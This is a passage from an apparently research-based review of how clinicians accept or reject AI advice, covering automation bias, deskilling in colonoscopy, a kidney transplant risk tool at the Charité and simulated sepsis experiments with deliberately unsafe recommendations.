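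When the tool's leading suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it listed the same diagnosis first in 55.8% of consultations, compared with 38.8% for physicians who could not. Cases that mislead the software evidently mislead doctors too, so the tool accounts for at most 17 of the 55.8 percentage points. With only 13 physicians, even that difference was not statistically significant. The physicians' overall accuracy, meaning that the right diagnosis was among the three they could submit, rose from 62.3% to 74.6% with the tool. One author works for the company that makes it.

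Doctors also follow wrong advice from people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers attributed the same incorrect advice to either an AI system or a human expert, and physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. However, a hospital's software can mislead more doctors than a mistaken colleague because it can repeat the same mistake on every ward.

Evidence from real care is more reassuring but less direct. The randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared clinical notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by physicians who did not. A classification program could hardly tell the two sets apart, and the researchers conclude that physicians had not simply adopted the chatbot's text. Nobody planted errors in that trial, so it gives no value for *r*. Comparing notes would also not detect a physician who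 took a diagnosis from the chatbot but wrote it up in their own words.

### Correct advice that doctors ignore

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported a trial in which 50 American physicians worked through difficult written cases. According to Sánchez, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only the usual reference works scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access to GPT-4 had better answers available but mostly didn't benefit from them. They may have asked poor questions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not measure why.

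In a trial of treatment decisions, the model improved physicians' performance, but *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* notes that physicians with the model did not outperform the model alone. Medical Economics reports a similar result from a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. It also describes "algorithm aversion", a tendency to override advice from software even after being told that the software is more accurate, and says that this is strongest among highly trained experts. Experience may therefore both raise *r* and lower *a*.

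Both rates can be calculated from an August 2026 study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Chanda, Wies and colleagues recruited 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with an answer from CORA, a language model that searches medical documents and cites them. CORA's wrong answers were its own errors. Across 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

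| First answer and CORA's answer | Decisions | Right after seeing CORA's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right, CORA right | 473 | 467 |
| Physician wrong, CORA right | 171 | 110 |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |

Chanda and colleagues publish the counts for the two kinds of disagreement, and the other rows are calculated from their totals. In 61 decisions, a physician who was wrong did not adopt CORA's correct answer, and in 17, a physician who was right switched to CORA's wrong answer. These doctors lost more than three times as many correct answers by ignoring good advice as by following bad advice.

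In the table, CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, so *p* in the inequality was 12.5%. The physicians ended with the right answer in 577 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right, which makes *a* about 90%. Where CORA was wrong, they ended with the right answer in 31 of 92 decisions, or 34%. Given their value of *a*, that share would have had to exceed 73% for review to beat blind acceptance. They made 215 errors alone and 128 with CORA, but would have made 92 if they had copied every answer. Even if they had kept all 48 of their own correct answers where CORA was wrong, they would have made 111 errors, so they also needed to accept more of the correct advice to beat blind acceptance.

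CORA's citations were supposed to help physicians decide. When physicians had been wrong and CORA was right, they accepted its answer in 77% of decisions if they judged that at least one citation supported it, compared with 34% if none seemed to. But when they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 decisions if a citation seemed to support CORA's, compared with 23 of 25 if none did. The physicians rated the citations themselves, and a doctor who already finds an answer convincing may read its sources more generously, so the citations may have had less influence than it appears.

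The exam questions and written cases in these studies contain all the relevant facts, and a language model can read them as well as a doctor can. On a ward, a doctor can find out what the record leaves out, such as the woman's steroid tablets, so these studies don't show that hospitals should take doctors out of the decision.

### Time pressure, seniority and false alarms

The two rates depend on working conditions as well as on the clinician. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. The experts had a time limit for half of the images. In about 7% of cases, a wrong AI estimate overturned an initially correct judgement.

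The time limit made these errors larger, because the experts moved further towards the AI's figure, but it did not make them more frequent. Experts relied on the AI less if they were more experienced or had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Rosbach and colleagues also cite earlier research with mixed results, in which time pressure sometimes made people rely less on automation.

Those mixed results may partly reflect what people do with advice they have no time to check. Suppose a doctor who checks an alert accepts 95% of the correct ones and rejects 80% of the false ones, but has time to check only half of them. If the doctor accepts the rest unread, *a* rises to 97.5% and *r* falls to 40%. If the doctor dismisses the rest unread, *a* falls to 47.5% and *r* rises to 90%. The same shortage of staff can therefore produce either pattern, depending on whether the doctor accepts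 or dismisses unread alerts.

Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, expect workload and fatigue to push clinicians towards accepting software recommendations. They argue that software sold as decision support replaces the clinician's decision if no human could assess its recommendation within a reasonable clinical time. They also warn that verification tasks can add to fatigue if clinicians experience them as rubber-stamping. This is an argument, not a measurement, but it fits with the finding in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer to software more when its output is harder to check, and that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong output more often than others.

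Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to a language model if they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study always answered before seeing the AI's advice, so they may have resisted wrong advice better than doctors who see a suggestion first, such as the night doctor who sees the sepsis alert before seeing the woman.

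Hierarchy probably matters too, though none of these experiments varied it. A junior doctor who dismisses an alert may have to defend that decision to a consultant, and if the consultant chose the software, accepting the alert is safer for the junior. This would lower *r*. If the consultant instead mocks the alert, the junior may be embarrassed to act on it, which would lower *a*. A nurse who thinks an alert is wrong may not have the authority to dismiss it.

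Repeated false alarms mainly lower *a*. Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing alerts with little or no thought after too many have been false or irrelevant. When five of six sepsis alerts are false, the habit isn't irrational. An older version of Epic's sepsis model was worse, and in a validation on 38,455 hospital stays that Sánchez describes, about 88% of its alerts were false and it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. A doctor who learned to ignore that model could easily go on ignoring its more accurate successor.

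Alert fatigue looks harmless in a simple count of errors, as in the earlier example of the doctor who dismissed 80% of the correct alerts. That doctor also rejected every false alert, so *r* is 100%, and a hospital that watched only for automation bias would think the doctor was doing very well.

A long run of correct advice makes people more complacent, which is why Dratsch and colleagues began their experiment with ten correct suggestions. Saadeh and colleagues describe complacency as partly "learned carelessness" and say that experts are no better protected against it than amateurs. The experiments with radiologists and pathologists suggest that experience gives some protection, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

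### Colonoscopy before and after AI

A clinician can reject wrong advice only if they can judge the case without it. If regular use of a tool weakens that ability, *r* will fall over time. In the 1,000-case example, a fall in *r* from 50% to 40% would mean that review adds five errors instead of preventing five.

The best-known evidence of such deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, software that marks suspicious spots on the screen during the examination raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points.

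*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. The centres introduced the software as part of a trial in which it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The same 19 doctors performed all the examinations compared, 795 in the three months before the introduction and 648 in the three months after. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was over 27 years.

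The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. A larger share of the patients were men after AI was introduced, and men have more adenomas, so that change should have raised the rate.

Budzyń and colleagues list many reasons for caution about their own findings. The most serious is that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the free capacity for patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Those patients may have differed from earlier ones in ways that weren't recorded. The doctors may also have worked faster, but the researchers had no data on how long they took to withdraw the camera, which would have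 shown this.

The fall was also largest in the centres that had started with high detection rates. In one of them, the rate fell 12 percentage points from 39.7%. This could be regression to the mean, which happens when an unusually good period is partly luck and a more ordinary one follows. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

In the study, the detection rate on days when the software was on was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% that the same centres had achieved before they had any software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors' unaided performance had declined, and that randomised trials may therefore have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose skills had weakened. But the rate would also be lower if the patients in the later months had fewer adenomas.

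Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. People with decades of practice are unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. They may have searched less carefully on days without the software because they had got used to its marks. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors could become less motivated and focused. If so, the fall might disappear soon after a doctor stopped using the software, whereas a loss of skill would require retraining.

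Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and Levartovsky and Kopylov published replies to the study. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible for the results, since other factors might have influenced them. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, "a reassuring signal".

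Sánchez last searched the literature in August 2026 and found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, though his search was not meant to be exhaustive. Deskilling from clinical AI is therefore plausible but not established. A convincing test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software for a long period, then have them all examine similar patients without it.

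### Skills that trainees never acquire

The Polish doctors had learned to find adenomas long before software marked them. A trainee who has always worked with the marks may never learn to find adenomas alone. This problem is different from deskilling and harder to detect. A hospital can compare an experienced doctor's results with that doctor's earlier results, but a trainee has none. The hospital would have to compare trainees who learned with the tool and trainees who learned without it, and the second group will become hard to find.

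So far there are mostly warnings about AI weakening trainees' diagnostic reasoning. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* argues that trainees need to practise listing possible diagnoses, putting the dangerous ones first and revising the list as new information arrives, and that a language model used as an answer engine does this work for them. The review also notes that a model can improve a trainee's immediate performance while reducing the number of hypotheses the trainee generates independently, so good results during training could hide the problem. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students, says there has been little empirical research on automation bias at this stage of training.

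In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, very experienced radiologists rejected wrong AI suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. But the experienced radiologists had spent most of their careers reading mammograms without AI. Today's beginners may not become equally good at rejecting wrong suggestions if they gain all of their experience with AI suggestions on the screen.

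## Interviews and a mock-up tool in kidney transplant care

Experienced doctors and beginners also responded differently to a tool for kidney transplant patients at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Researchers first tested the tool in an experiment on old records, then interviewed doctors who had tried it, and finally ran a randomised trial in the clinic. The experiment and the interviews were part of vALID, a project that Germany's research ministry funded from 2020 to 2023. The project brought together ethicists in Erlangen, lawyers in Hanover, computer scientists at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, and kidney specialists at the Charité, according to FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg's *AI-Driven Decision-Making in the Clinic*. Patrik Hummel, who worked on both the experiment and the interviews, also co-wrote Braun and colleagues' 2020 paper and Hille and colleagues' review.

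The vALID project asked clinicians questions about mock-ups, which are prototypes or imitations of a tool that clinicians can try before it affects any patient's care. The researchers suspected that ideas such as trust and responsibility would shift depending on how a tool fits into clinical decisions, so they wanted clinicians to react to specific designs. Doctors who are asked about AI in general have to imagine a tool, and they may imagine quite different ones. An experiment with a mock-up avoids this problem, but it records what doctors decide without showing how they got there.

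### A forecast for the next 90 days

People with a transplanted kidney take drugs that suppress their immune system. Too low a dose may let the immune system attack the kidney (rejection), while too high a dose makes infections more likely. If the kidney stops working altogether (graft loss), the patient needs dialysis or another transplant. Doctors can adjust the drugs to lower these risks, but they see each patient for a check-up only three or four times a year and have to take in years of results in a short time.

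Roller, Mayrdorfer and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of a clinical decision support system*, describe a tool meant to help with this by estimating the risk of rejection and of graft loss within the next 90 days. Like Epic's sepsis model, it consists of many small decision trees. The researchers built it from the records of 1,516 patients, and it uses about 300 items of data for each forecast. A dashboard shows the doctor a risk score from 0 to 100, its course over the past year, a colour zone (green, yellow or red), and the items that influenced the score most.

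One of the five most important items for rejection is the number of laboratory results from the past 60 days. Doctors order more tests when a patient worries them, so the score partly reflects their own concern, as in the invented sepsis model that relied on orders for blood cultures. A doctor who has ordered extra tests could mistake a higher score for independent confirmation. The effect is probably modest, because blood creatinine, a standard measure of how well a kidney filters, had about four times as much weight in the model.

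### Eight physicians and 120 patients

Four junior and four senior physicians took part in the reader study, an experiment in which clinicians judge recorded cases with and without a tool. In the first part, each physician read the records of 15 patients and estimated how likely rejection and graft loss were. In the second part, each did the same for 15 different patients with the dashboard on the screen. They had up to 30 minutes per patient. One physician working alone and another who could see the dashboard assessed each of the 120 patients.

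Roller and colleagues selected the patients so that there would be enough bad outcomes to study, and 25 of the 120 had a rejection within 90 days. The physicians' estimates gave these AUCs:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection, all physicians | 0.641 | 0.631 |
| Rejection, juniors | 0.571 | 0.755 |
| Rejection, seniors | 0.713 | 0.487 |
| Graft loss, all physicians | 0.807 | 0.778 |
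| Graft loss, juniors | 0.807 | 0.828 |
| Graft loss, seniors | 0.811 | 0.732 |

The tool influenced the physicians' estimates. Without it, their estimates were on average about six points higher than its scores, and with it the average difference was close to zero. The standard deviation of the differences also fell from 31 points to 24. The tool alone had an AUC of 0.942 for graft loss, clearly better than the unaided physicians. Its AUC for rejection was 0.747, a smaller lead over them that could be due to chance. The physicians did not become more accurate with the tool, although moving towards its scores should have helped.

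One explanation is that physicians followed the tool for the wrong patients. A physician who accepts its low scores but doubts its high ones will agree with it more often without getting better at finding rejections. The results fit this explanation. Physicians gave a probability above 50% to 32% of the patients who went on to have a rejection when they used the tool, compared with 48% without it. They also gave fewer false alarms with the tool, 12 instead of 16. But 25 rejections are too few to rule out a moderate improvement in accuracy, and different physicians judged each patient in the two parts, so some of the change may come from which physician read which record.

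The results for juniors and seniors are even less certain. Each AUC in those rows comes from four physicians and 60 patients, about a dozen of whom had a rejection. For the juniors' gain in predicting rejection, Roller and colleagues report a p-value of 0.075 from a test for a difference in one direction only. Testing both directions would give about 0.15. For the seniors' loss, a rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.48 worse to 0.02 better. The calculation assumes that both groups had equal numbers of rejections and ignores differences between individual physicians, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

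Roller, Burchardt and colleagues (2023), in *When performance is not enough*, found the same pattern when eight physicians predicted severe infections. With the tool, the juniors' AUC rose from 0.578 to 0.640 and the seniors' fell from 0.677 to 0.615. The two papers describe nearly identical set-ups, so these were probably the same eight people, in which case the second paper's result adds little independent support.

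The 2022 paper suggests that senior physicians may be more confident in their own opinions and junior ones more open to new technology. But seniors who ignored the tool should have done about as well as before. The seniors' estimates also moved closer to the tool's scores, with a standard deviation that fell about as much as the juniors'. So the seniors reacted to the tool in some way that didn't help them, and the study can't show how.

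The juniors' AUC of 0.755 for rejection is almost the same as the tool's, so they may have improved largely by deferring to it. That would still be good for patients as long as the tool forecasts better than they do, but it wouldn't show that the juniors could tell when the tool was wrong.

### Two separate warnings

Roller and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the physician and the tool assessed each patient separately and a warning from either one counted.

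| | Rejections caught, of 25 | False alarms among 95 other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 12 (48%) | 16 |
| Tool alone | 14 (56%) | 29 |
| Physicians who saw the tool's output | 8 (32%) | 12 |
| Separate judgements, pooled | 19 (76%) | about 38 |

Unaided physicians and the tool caught the same 7 rejections. The physicians caught another 5 that the tool missed, and the tool caught another 7 that the physicians missed, for a total of 19. Physicians with the dashboard caught 8, all among those 19.

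Pooling does better because it keeps both the physician's warning and the tool's. A physician who looks at the dashboard gives only one estimate, which may not reflect both warnings. A green score may ease the physician's worry, or the physician may discount a yellow score after seeing nothing wrong in the record. Physicians with the dashboard caught 1 of the 5 rejections that only unaided colleagues had caught, 2 of the 7 that only the tool had caught, and 5 of the 7 that both had caught. These numbers are small, and because the unaided estimates came from other people, nobody can say that a particular physician changed a correct judgement to a wrong one.

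The way Roller and colleagues counted warnings also contributes to the gap. They counted a physician's estimate as a warning only if it was above 50%, but counted any yellow or red score from the tool as one. Suppose the yellow zone started at 35, and a physician who would have estimated 55% sees a yellow score of 40 and settles on 45%. Her estimate no longer counts as a warning, although the score that led her to lower it does.

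Pooling also catches more rejections because it flags more patients, about 57 of the 120, compared with 20 for the physicians who saw the tool. In everyday care, where rejection is much rarer than in this sample, most of those warnings would be false. If 20 of 1,000 patients had a rejection, pooling at the same rates would catch about 15 of them and raise about 390 false alarms. A hospital would need a higher threshold for flagging patients, which would reduce pooling's advantage.

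Nobody has also tested a procedure that achieves the 76%. The figure assumes that somebody acts on every warning, but a physician who receives the tool's warning separately can still dismiss it. In the infection study, either the physicians working alone or the tool caught 29 of 38 infections, again 76%, compared with 37% for physicians who saw the tool's output. Roller and colleagues conclude that the tool might work better as a double check after the physician has formed an opinion, raising an alarm only if the physician seems to have missed a risk.

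### Fourteen physicians on how they used it

The tool had outperformed the physicians but had not improved their estimates, which raised the question of what it would add in practice. *Nothing works without the doctor* (Samhammer, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 14 physicians who had tried the tool, seven senior and seven junior. The published reader study covers only eight physicians, and neither paper links individual interviews to estimates, so readers cannot check whether physicians who described working carefully also made better forecasts.

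The interviews were semi-structured, so the interviewers had a list of topics but let the physicians answer in their own words and bring up other subjects. The list covered the experiment, trust, transparency and responsibility. The researchers labelled each relevant passage in the transcripts with a code for its subject. For example, a remark about reading the record before looking at the score might get the code "own assessment first". One researcher coded three interviews, and another checked the codes. The team then discussed the codes with other scientists, revised them and applied them to the remaining eleven interviews. Finally, two researchers interpreted the passages under each code.

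The physicians used the tool in two ways. Some took its score as a starting point. One said the score gave her a direction, which she then checked against the record, and that this saved her work. Others treated the score as a second opinion, making their own assessment first and then using the tool to look for anything they had missed. One physician said she did this "because otherwise one becomes so lazy in thinking", although it meant extra work. Samhammer and colleagues say that a large proportion preferred to judge first, but they don't give a number.

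This matters for interpreting the reader study because its second part mixed the two ways of working, and physicians may defer more to a score they see before judging for themselves. The average result of −0.01 for rejection could combine a benefit in one group with harm in the other. Researchers could not have detected this from the estimates alone. Roller and colleagues write in their 2023 paper that the interviews will help them decide whether to prescribe an order in future experiments.

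The interviews also suggest why physicians may have missed some of the rejections that the tool caught. They distrusted the tool less when its score matched their own assessment. When it differed, most questioned their assessment, but some went back to their own view if they couldn't understand the score. One physician said she simply ignored scores she found "completely absurd". But the tool can correct a doctor only when its score differs from the doctor's assessment. Roller and colleagues reviewed the bad outcomes that only the tool had predicted and found that most were not obvious at first sight, so a warning about one of these patients could easily seem absurd.

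### The wish to change what goes in

Several physicians wanted to know more about how the tool arrived at its scores. Two other suggestions were that it should link to relevant research and that users should be able to influence which items it considers. After their experiments, Roller and colleagues mention similar wishes, such as leaving out an item or giving it more weight. They add that a physician might want to choose between a version that misses few infections and one that raises few false alarms.

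Samhammer and colleagues interpret the wish to influence the tool as a wish for control, and connect it with meaningful human control. In their view, a physician must be able to judge when to use the tool and how to interpret its output for a particular patient. Access to the inputs could help. Suppose a patient has had many blood tests because she is in a drug study. Her physician knows the tests don't indicate concern about her kidney, and could leave the number of results out of the inputs to see how much the score falls.

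But a physician who can change the inputs can also keep changing them until the score matches what they already think. The result would look like an independent opinion without being one. The accuracy figures would no longer apply, because the researchers tested the model with all its inputs. A safer design might show the original score next to the altered one and record the change. Choosing a different balance between missed cases and false alarms is less risky, because the hospital can test several thresholds in advance.

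The interviewees wanted evidence as well as explanations. They said studies should establish that a tool works and doesn't disadvantage certain groups, and they accepted that nobody could make every step of the calculation understandable. They needed to understand enough to explain a result to the patient, since presenting bare figures would seem untrustworthy. In the debate over heat maps, by contrast, the purpose of explanations was to catch errors. An explanation might be good enough for a conversation with a patient and still not help the physician notice that the score is wrong.

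The physicians also saw themselves as responsible for the decision, with or without the tool. Some feared a responsibility gap if physicians did not answer for decisions made with AI. One said the patient had the final authority, because treatment would fail without the patient's willingness. They also worried that younger colleagues would rely on AI before developing their own instincts. The reader study suggests that younger physicians gained most from the tool, but it measured only one session.

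### What people say about their own behaviour

Interviews are a good way to learn how physicians understand their work, including steps the data don't record, but they can't establish how physicians behave. The interviewees did not think that using the tool meant letting it decide. But in the reader study, physicians' estimates moved towards the tool's scores, and physicians may not notice how far a number on the screen has shifted their judgement. Moving towards a better forecast doesn't mean giving up control, though. To find out whether physicians can still resist the tool, researchers have to observe what they do when it is wrong.

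These interviews also call for caution because all the interviewees worked at the institution that had helped develop the tool. One of the two interviewers, Bilgin Osmanodja, belonged to its kidney department and had helped run the reader study. Physicians may have been more polite about the tool than they would have been with a stranger. Samhammer and colleagues point out that the experiment may have influenced attitudes. They also say future work should include other health professionals, patients and developers.

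Darla, Miltz and colleagues surveyed a wider range of staff in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026). Their 57 respondents at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta included nurses and pharmacists as well as physicians, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments. Three-quarters would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient on a ward, but only 44% would for a critically ill patient in intensive care. About four in five said relying too much on AI could harm patients, and the same share said understanding its output increased their trust.

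These figures come from questions about imagined situations. A doctor who reports distrusting AI in emergencies may still follow it at two in the morning, when checking takes too long. The link between understanding and trust is also less reassuring than it seems, given how little heat maps helped in the study by Jabbour and colleagues. The number of people invited to the Emory survey is unknown, so its respondents may have been unusually interested in AI.

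Darla and colleagues also interviewed 11 clinicians and showed them mock-ups of an alert that suggests a different intravenous fluid for some patients with infections. Ten preferred an opt-in version, and eight preferred wording that didn't mention growing acceptance of AI. The clinicians favoured designs that preserved their autonomy, much as the kidney specialists had wanted to keep their own judgement. But each pair of mock-ups differed in several ways, so it's unclear which feature mattered. Several of the researchers were also involved in the trial the alert was built for.

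None of this shows how patients see the tools. In *Perspectives of patients and clinicians on big data and AI in health* (2024), Hummel and colleagues gathered the views of patients and clinicians through individual interviews and focus groups. They wrote that the comparison of different groups' views was still at an early stage. Such a comparison can find disagreements that interviews with physicians alone would miss. For example, a physician may sincerely report having explained a risk score to a patient who came away thinking that the kidney was certain to fail.

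### The tool reaches the clinic

A later version of the kidney tool entered routine care in a randomised trial called PRIMA-AI. More than half of transplant recipients eventually lose the kidney, and the rest die with it still working. Those who lose it must choose between different forms of dialysis, another transplant and palliative care. The best choice depends partly on what matters to the patient, and preparing in time can avoid an emergency start on dialysis. In an earlier study, only 13% of patients had discussed these options with their doctor.

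In *Investigating the Impact of AI on Shared Decision-Making in Post-Kidney Transplant Care*, Osmanodja, Sassi and colleagues (2024) planned to test whether a risk score would lead to more of these conversations. They hoped the score would also improve shared decision-making, in which clinician and patient choose care together based on the evidence and the patient's values. The model now predicted graft loss within a year instead of 90 days. Physicians received training on the model's underlying data and performance, and could then open the score in the electronic record for patients in the intervention group.

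The protocol let physicians reject a recommendation without justifying the decision. A physician who agreed with a high score was to discuss the risk when there was enough time, or at the next appointment. A physician who disagreed was to reconsider the patient's risk factors, but could then ignore the score.

*Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* (Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 76 patients whose transplanted kidneys already worked poorly. After 12 months, 14 of 36 patients in the intervention group (39%) remembered a conversation about their options after graft loss, compared with 16 of 40 in the usual-care group (40%). The groups also did not differ in how they rated shared decision-making or their relationship with the physician.

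Physicians had hardly used the tool. In a survey after the trial, one said that they had used it at every visit by a patient in the intervention group, but all the others reported using it at between 0% and 30% of these visits. These are the physicians' own estimates, so they may be somewhat off. The reasons they gave were mostly practical:

- The score had no immediate consequence for treatment, or they saw no need for it.
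- They lacked time during the visit.
- The score was in a separate tab of the record.
- No alert appeared when the risk was high.

The earlier stages could not have shown that physicians wouldn't open the tool during a busy clinic. In the reader study, the dashboard was part of the task, and the physicians had up to half an hour for each patient. The interviewees had also just used the tool in an experiment on old records, and their suggestions mostly concerned explanations, inputs and links to other programs.

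Physicians in the experiment had also made forecasts, whereas in the clinic they had to decide what to do. Every patient in the trial had a poorly working kidney, and their physicians already knew this. Some of these patients remain stable for a long time, and Osmanodja and colleagues note that physicians may think it harmful to bring up dialysis too early. Even with a more accurate forecast, physicians still have to judge when to have that conversation. The model still ranked these patients well, with an AUC of 0.92, although only ten of them lost their kidney during the trial.

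The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. The researchers had wanted 122 patients but stopped early because recruitment was slow and funding was limited. They had also expected only 10–15% of patients with usual care to have a conversation, and hoped the tool would raise this to 40–45%. In the trial, 40% of patients with usual care had one, possibly because physicians talk about the future more often with patients whose kidneys are failing. A calculation from the published counts puts the rate 1 percentage point higher with usual care, with a 95% confidence interval from 23 points higher with usual care to 21 points higher with the tool. With so few patients, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the tool had raised the rate to about 70%.

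Including more patients would have narrowed that interval, but it wouldn't have made physicians any more likely to use the score. The trial tested whether putting a score in the record helps, so it provides little evidence about how a conversation changes when the physician actually looks at the score.

In one sense the physicians were firmly in control, because a score they never opened could not influence their decisions. But it also could not help them correct a mistake. A hospital that counted overrides would have learned nothing from the count, since physicians can't reject a score they haven't seen. Automation bias, the opposite risk, could not arise for the same reason.

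An alert might have increased use of the tool. The developers had decided against one because several physicians thought the score was irrelevant to their daily work, which alerts could have disrupted. Osmanodja and colleagues contrast their result with that of a cancer trial by Manz and colleagues, in which clinicians received weekly lists of high-risk patients, emails comparing them with their peers, and text messages before appointments. The combination led to more conversations about serious illness, but it is uncertain which part worked. Pressure to match their peers could also lead clinicians to have conversations that don't suit the patient.

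They also propose informing the patients. A letter before the visit could tell patients that it was time to discuss what would happen if the kidney failed, so that they could raise the subject themselves even if the physician never opened the tab. At the start of the trial, 48% of the 71 patients who answered the question wanted to make the final decision about dialysis or another transplant themselves, usually after considering their doctor's opinion. Another 44% wanted to share the decision, and 8% preferred to leave it to the doctor. On average, the decisions they experienced were slightly more doctor-led than they wanted.

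## Experiments in simulated wards

In a simulation experiment, clinicians treat a mannequin or another simulated patient in a staged clinical setting, and the researchers decide what the software recommends. The researchers can plant wrong recommendations without endangering anyone, which was not possible in the Berlin trial because its patients were real. The clinicians also have a simulated patient to treat, whereas the physicians in the earlier reader study had only records.

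A simulated ward adds several things to a reader study. The physician can examine the patient as well as the record. A nurse asks for an order, so the physician has to turn a general impression into a specific dose, which the nurse may dispute. The patient can get worse while the team is thinking. Researchers can also make the AI's advice dangerous without putting anyone at risk.

Some simulations reproduce only part of a ward's working conditions. In the study by Cusacovich and colleagues, family physicians sat at home with headsets and talked to a virtual patient. Their consultations took 10.7% longer with the diagnostic tool, but the simulation did not include a nurse waiting for an order or a patient collapsing.

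### Six patients with sepsis

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 38 intensive care physicians at Imperial College London. The simulated ward had a mannequin, a monitor with vital signs, a paper chart, a handover note and a screen for the AI's recommendations. A researcher played the bedside nurse and gave only standardised answers.

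Each physician saw six patients with sepsis from causes such as pneumonia or an infected heart valve. After assessing the patient, the physician chose the next hour's doses of intravenous fluid and of noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Far too much or too little of either can kill, but nobody knows the best dose for a particular patient. The physician also said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion. The screen then showed the AI's doses, and the physician made both decisions again. Finally, the physician said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

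The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI system, and each physician got four safe ones and two unsafe ones. The unsafe ones were extreme, such as a large increase in noradrenaline for a patient with leaky heart valves and high blood pressure. Each patient case had both a safe and an unsafe recommendation, so the researchers could compare physicians who received different advice on the same case. The first recommendation was always safe, to build some trust. The researchers told the physicians that the AI had performed well on past records but that nobody had yet tested it on new patients.

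| | Unsafe advice | Safe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations shown | 76 | 152 |
| Physician would stop it | 83% | 29% |
| Physician wanted a senior opinion after seeing it | 57% | 36% |

Physicians rejected wrong advice about 83% of the time (*r*) and accepted correct advice about 71% of the time (*a*). But stopping a safe dose was not necessarily a mistake. The physicians' own first doses for the same patient varied widely, so some may have preferred a different reasonable dose.

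The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, saying that physicians rejected 92% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones, but it counts the two differently. The 92% includes physicians who would have let the dose through but wanted to ask a senior colleague, while the 29% counts only those who would have stopped it. Physicians also wanted a senior opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any advice, so asking for one doesn't prove they had noticed a problem. The 83% is the fairer figure, and it means about 13 of the 76 unsafe doses would have reached the patient unless a senior colleague stepped in.

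Unsafe advice could also affect physicians who rejected it. After unsafe advice, the noradrenaline dose shifted by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute on average, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Festor and colleagues calculated how far each physician moved towards the AI's dose:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (AI's dose − first dose)

An influence of 0 means that the physician ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it fully. Suppose a physician first orders a dose of 0.10, sees an unsafe recommendation of 0.50 and settles on 0.18. She has moved 0.08 of the 0.40 between her first dose and the recommendation, so the influence is 0.2. She counts as having caught the error because she would stop the 0.50 dose, but she has nearly doubled her own dose after seeing it. Festor and colleagues found no significant difference in influence between safe and unsafe advice.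 The physicians mostly recognised that the unsafe doses were unacceptable, but they may still have given them some weight. Those who changed their doses most tended to ask for a senior opinion, which might have corrected some of the new doses.

Junior physicians, with less than five years in intensive care, wanted a senior opinion much more often than senior physicians did (70% against 28%). Reportedly, 79% of juniors and 83% of seniors would stop unsafe advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These two figures don't average to the overall 83%, so one of the three is probably an error. Festor and colleagues suggest that juniors might use some tools only if they can get senior advice. In the experiment, though, asking for that advice took no effort, while a junior on a real ward may have to wake a consultant.

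In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to talk the physician out of stopping the dose. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, gave in and accepted a dose they had meant to stop. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 18%. A consultant would probably have persuaded more juniors than the nurse did.

### Where the physicians looked

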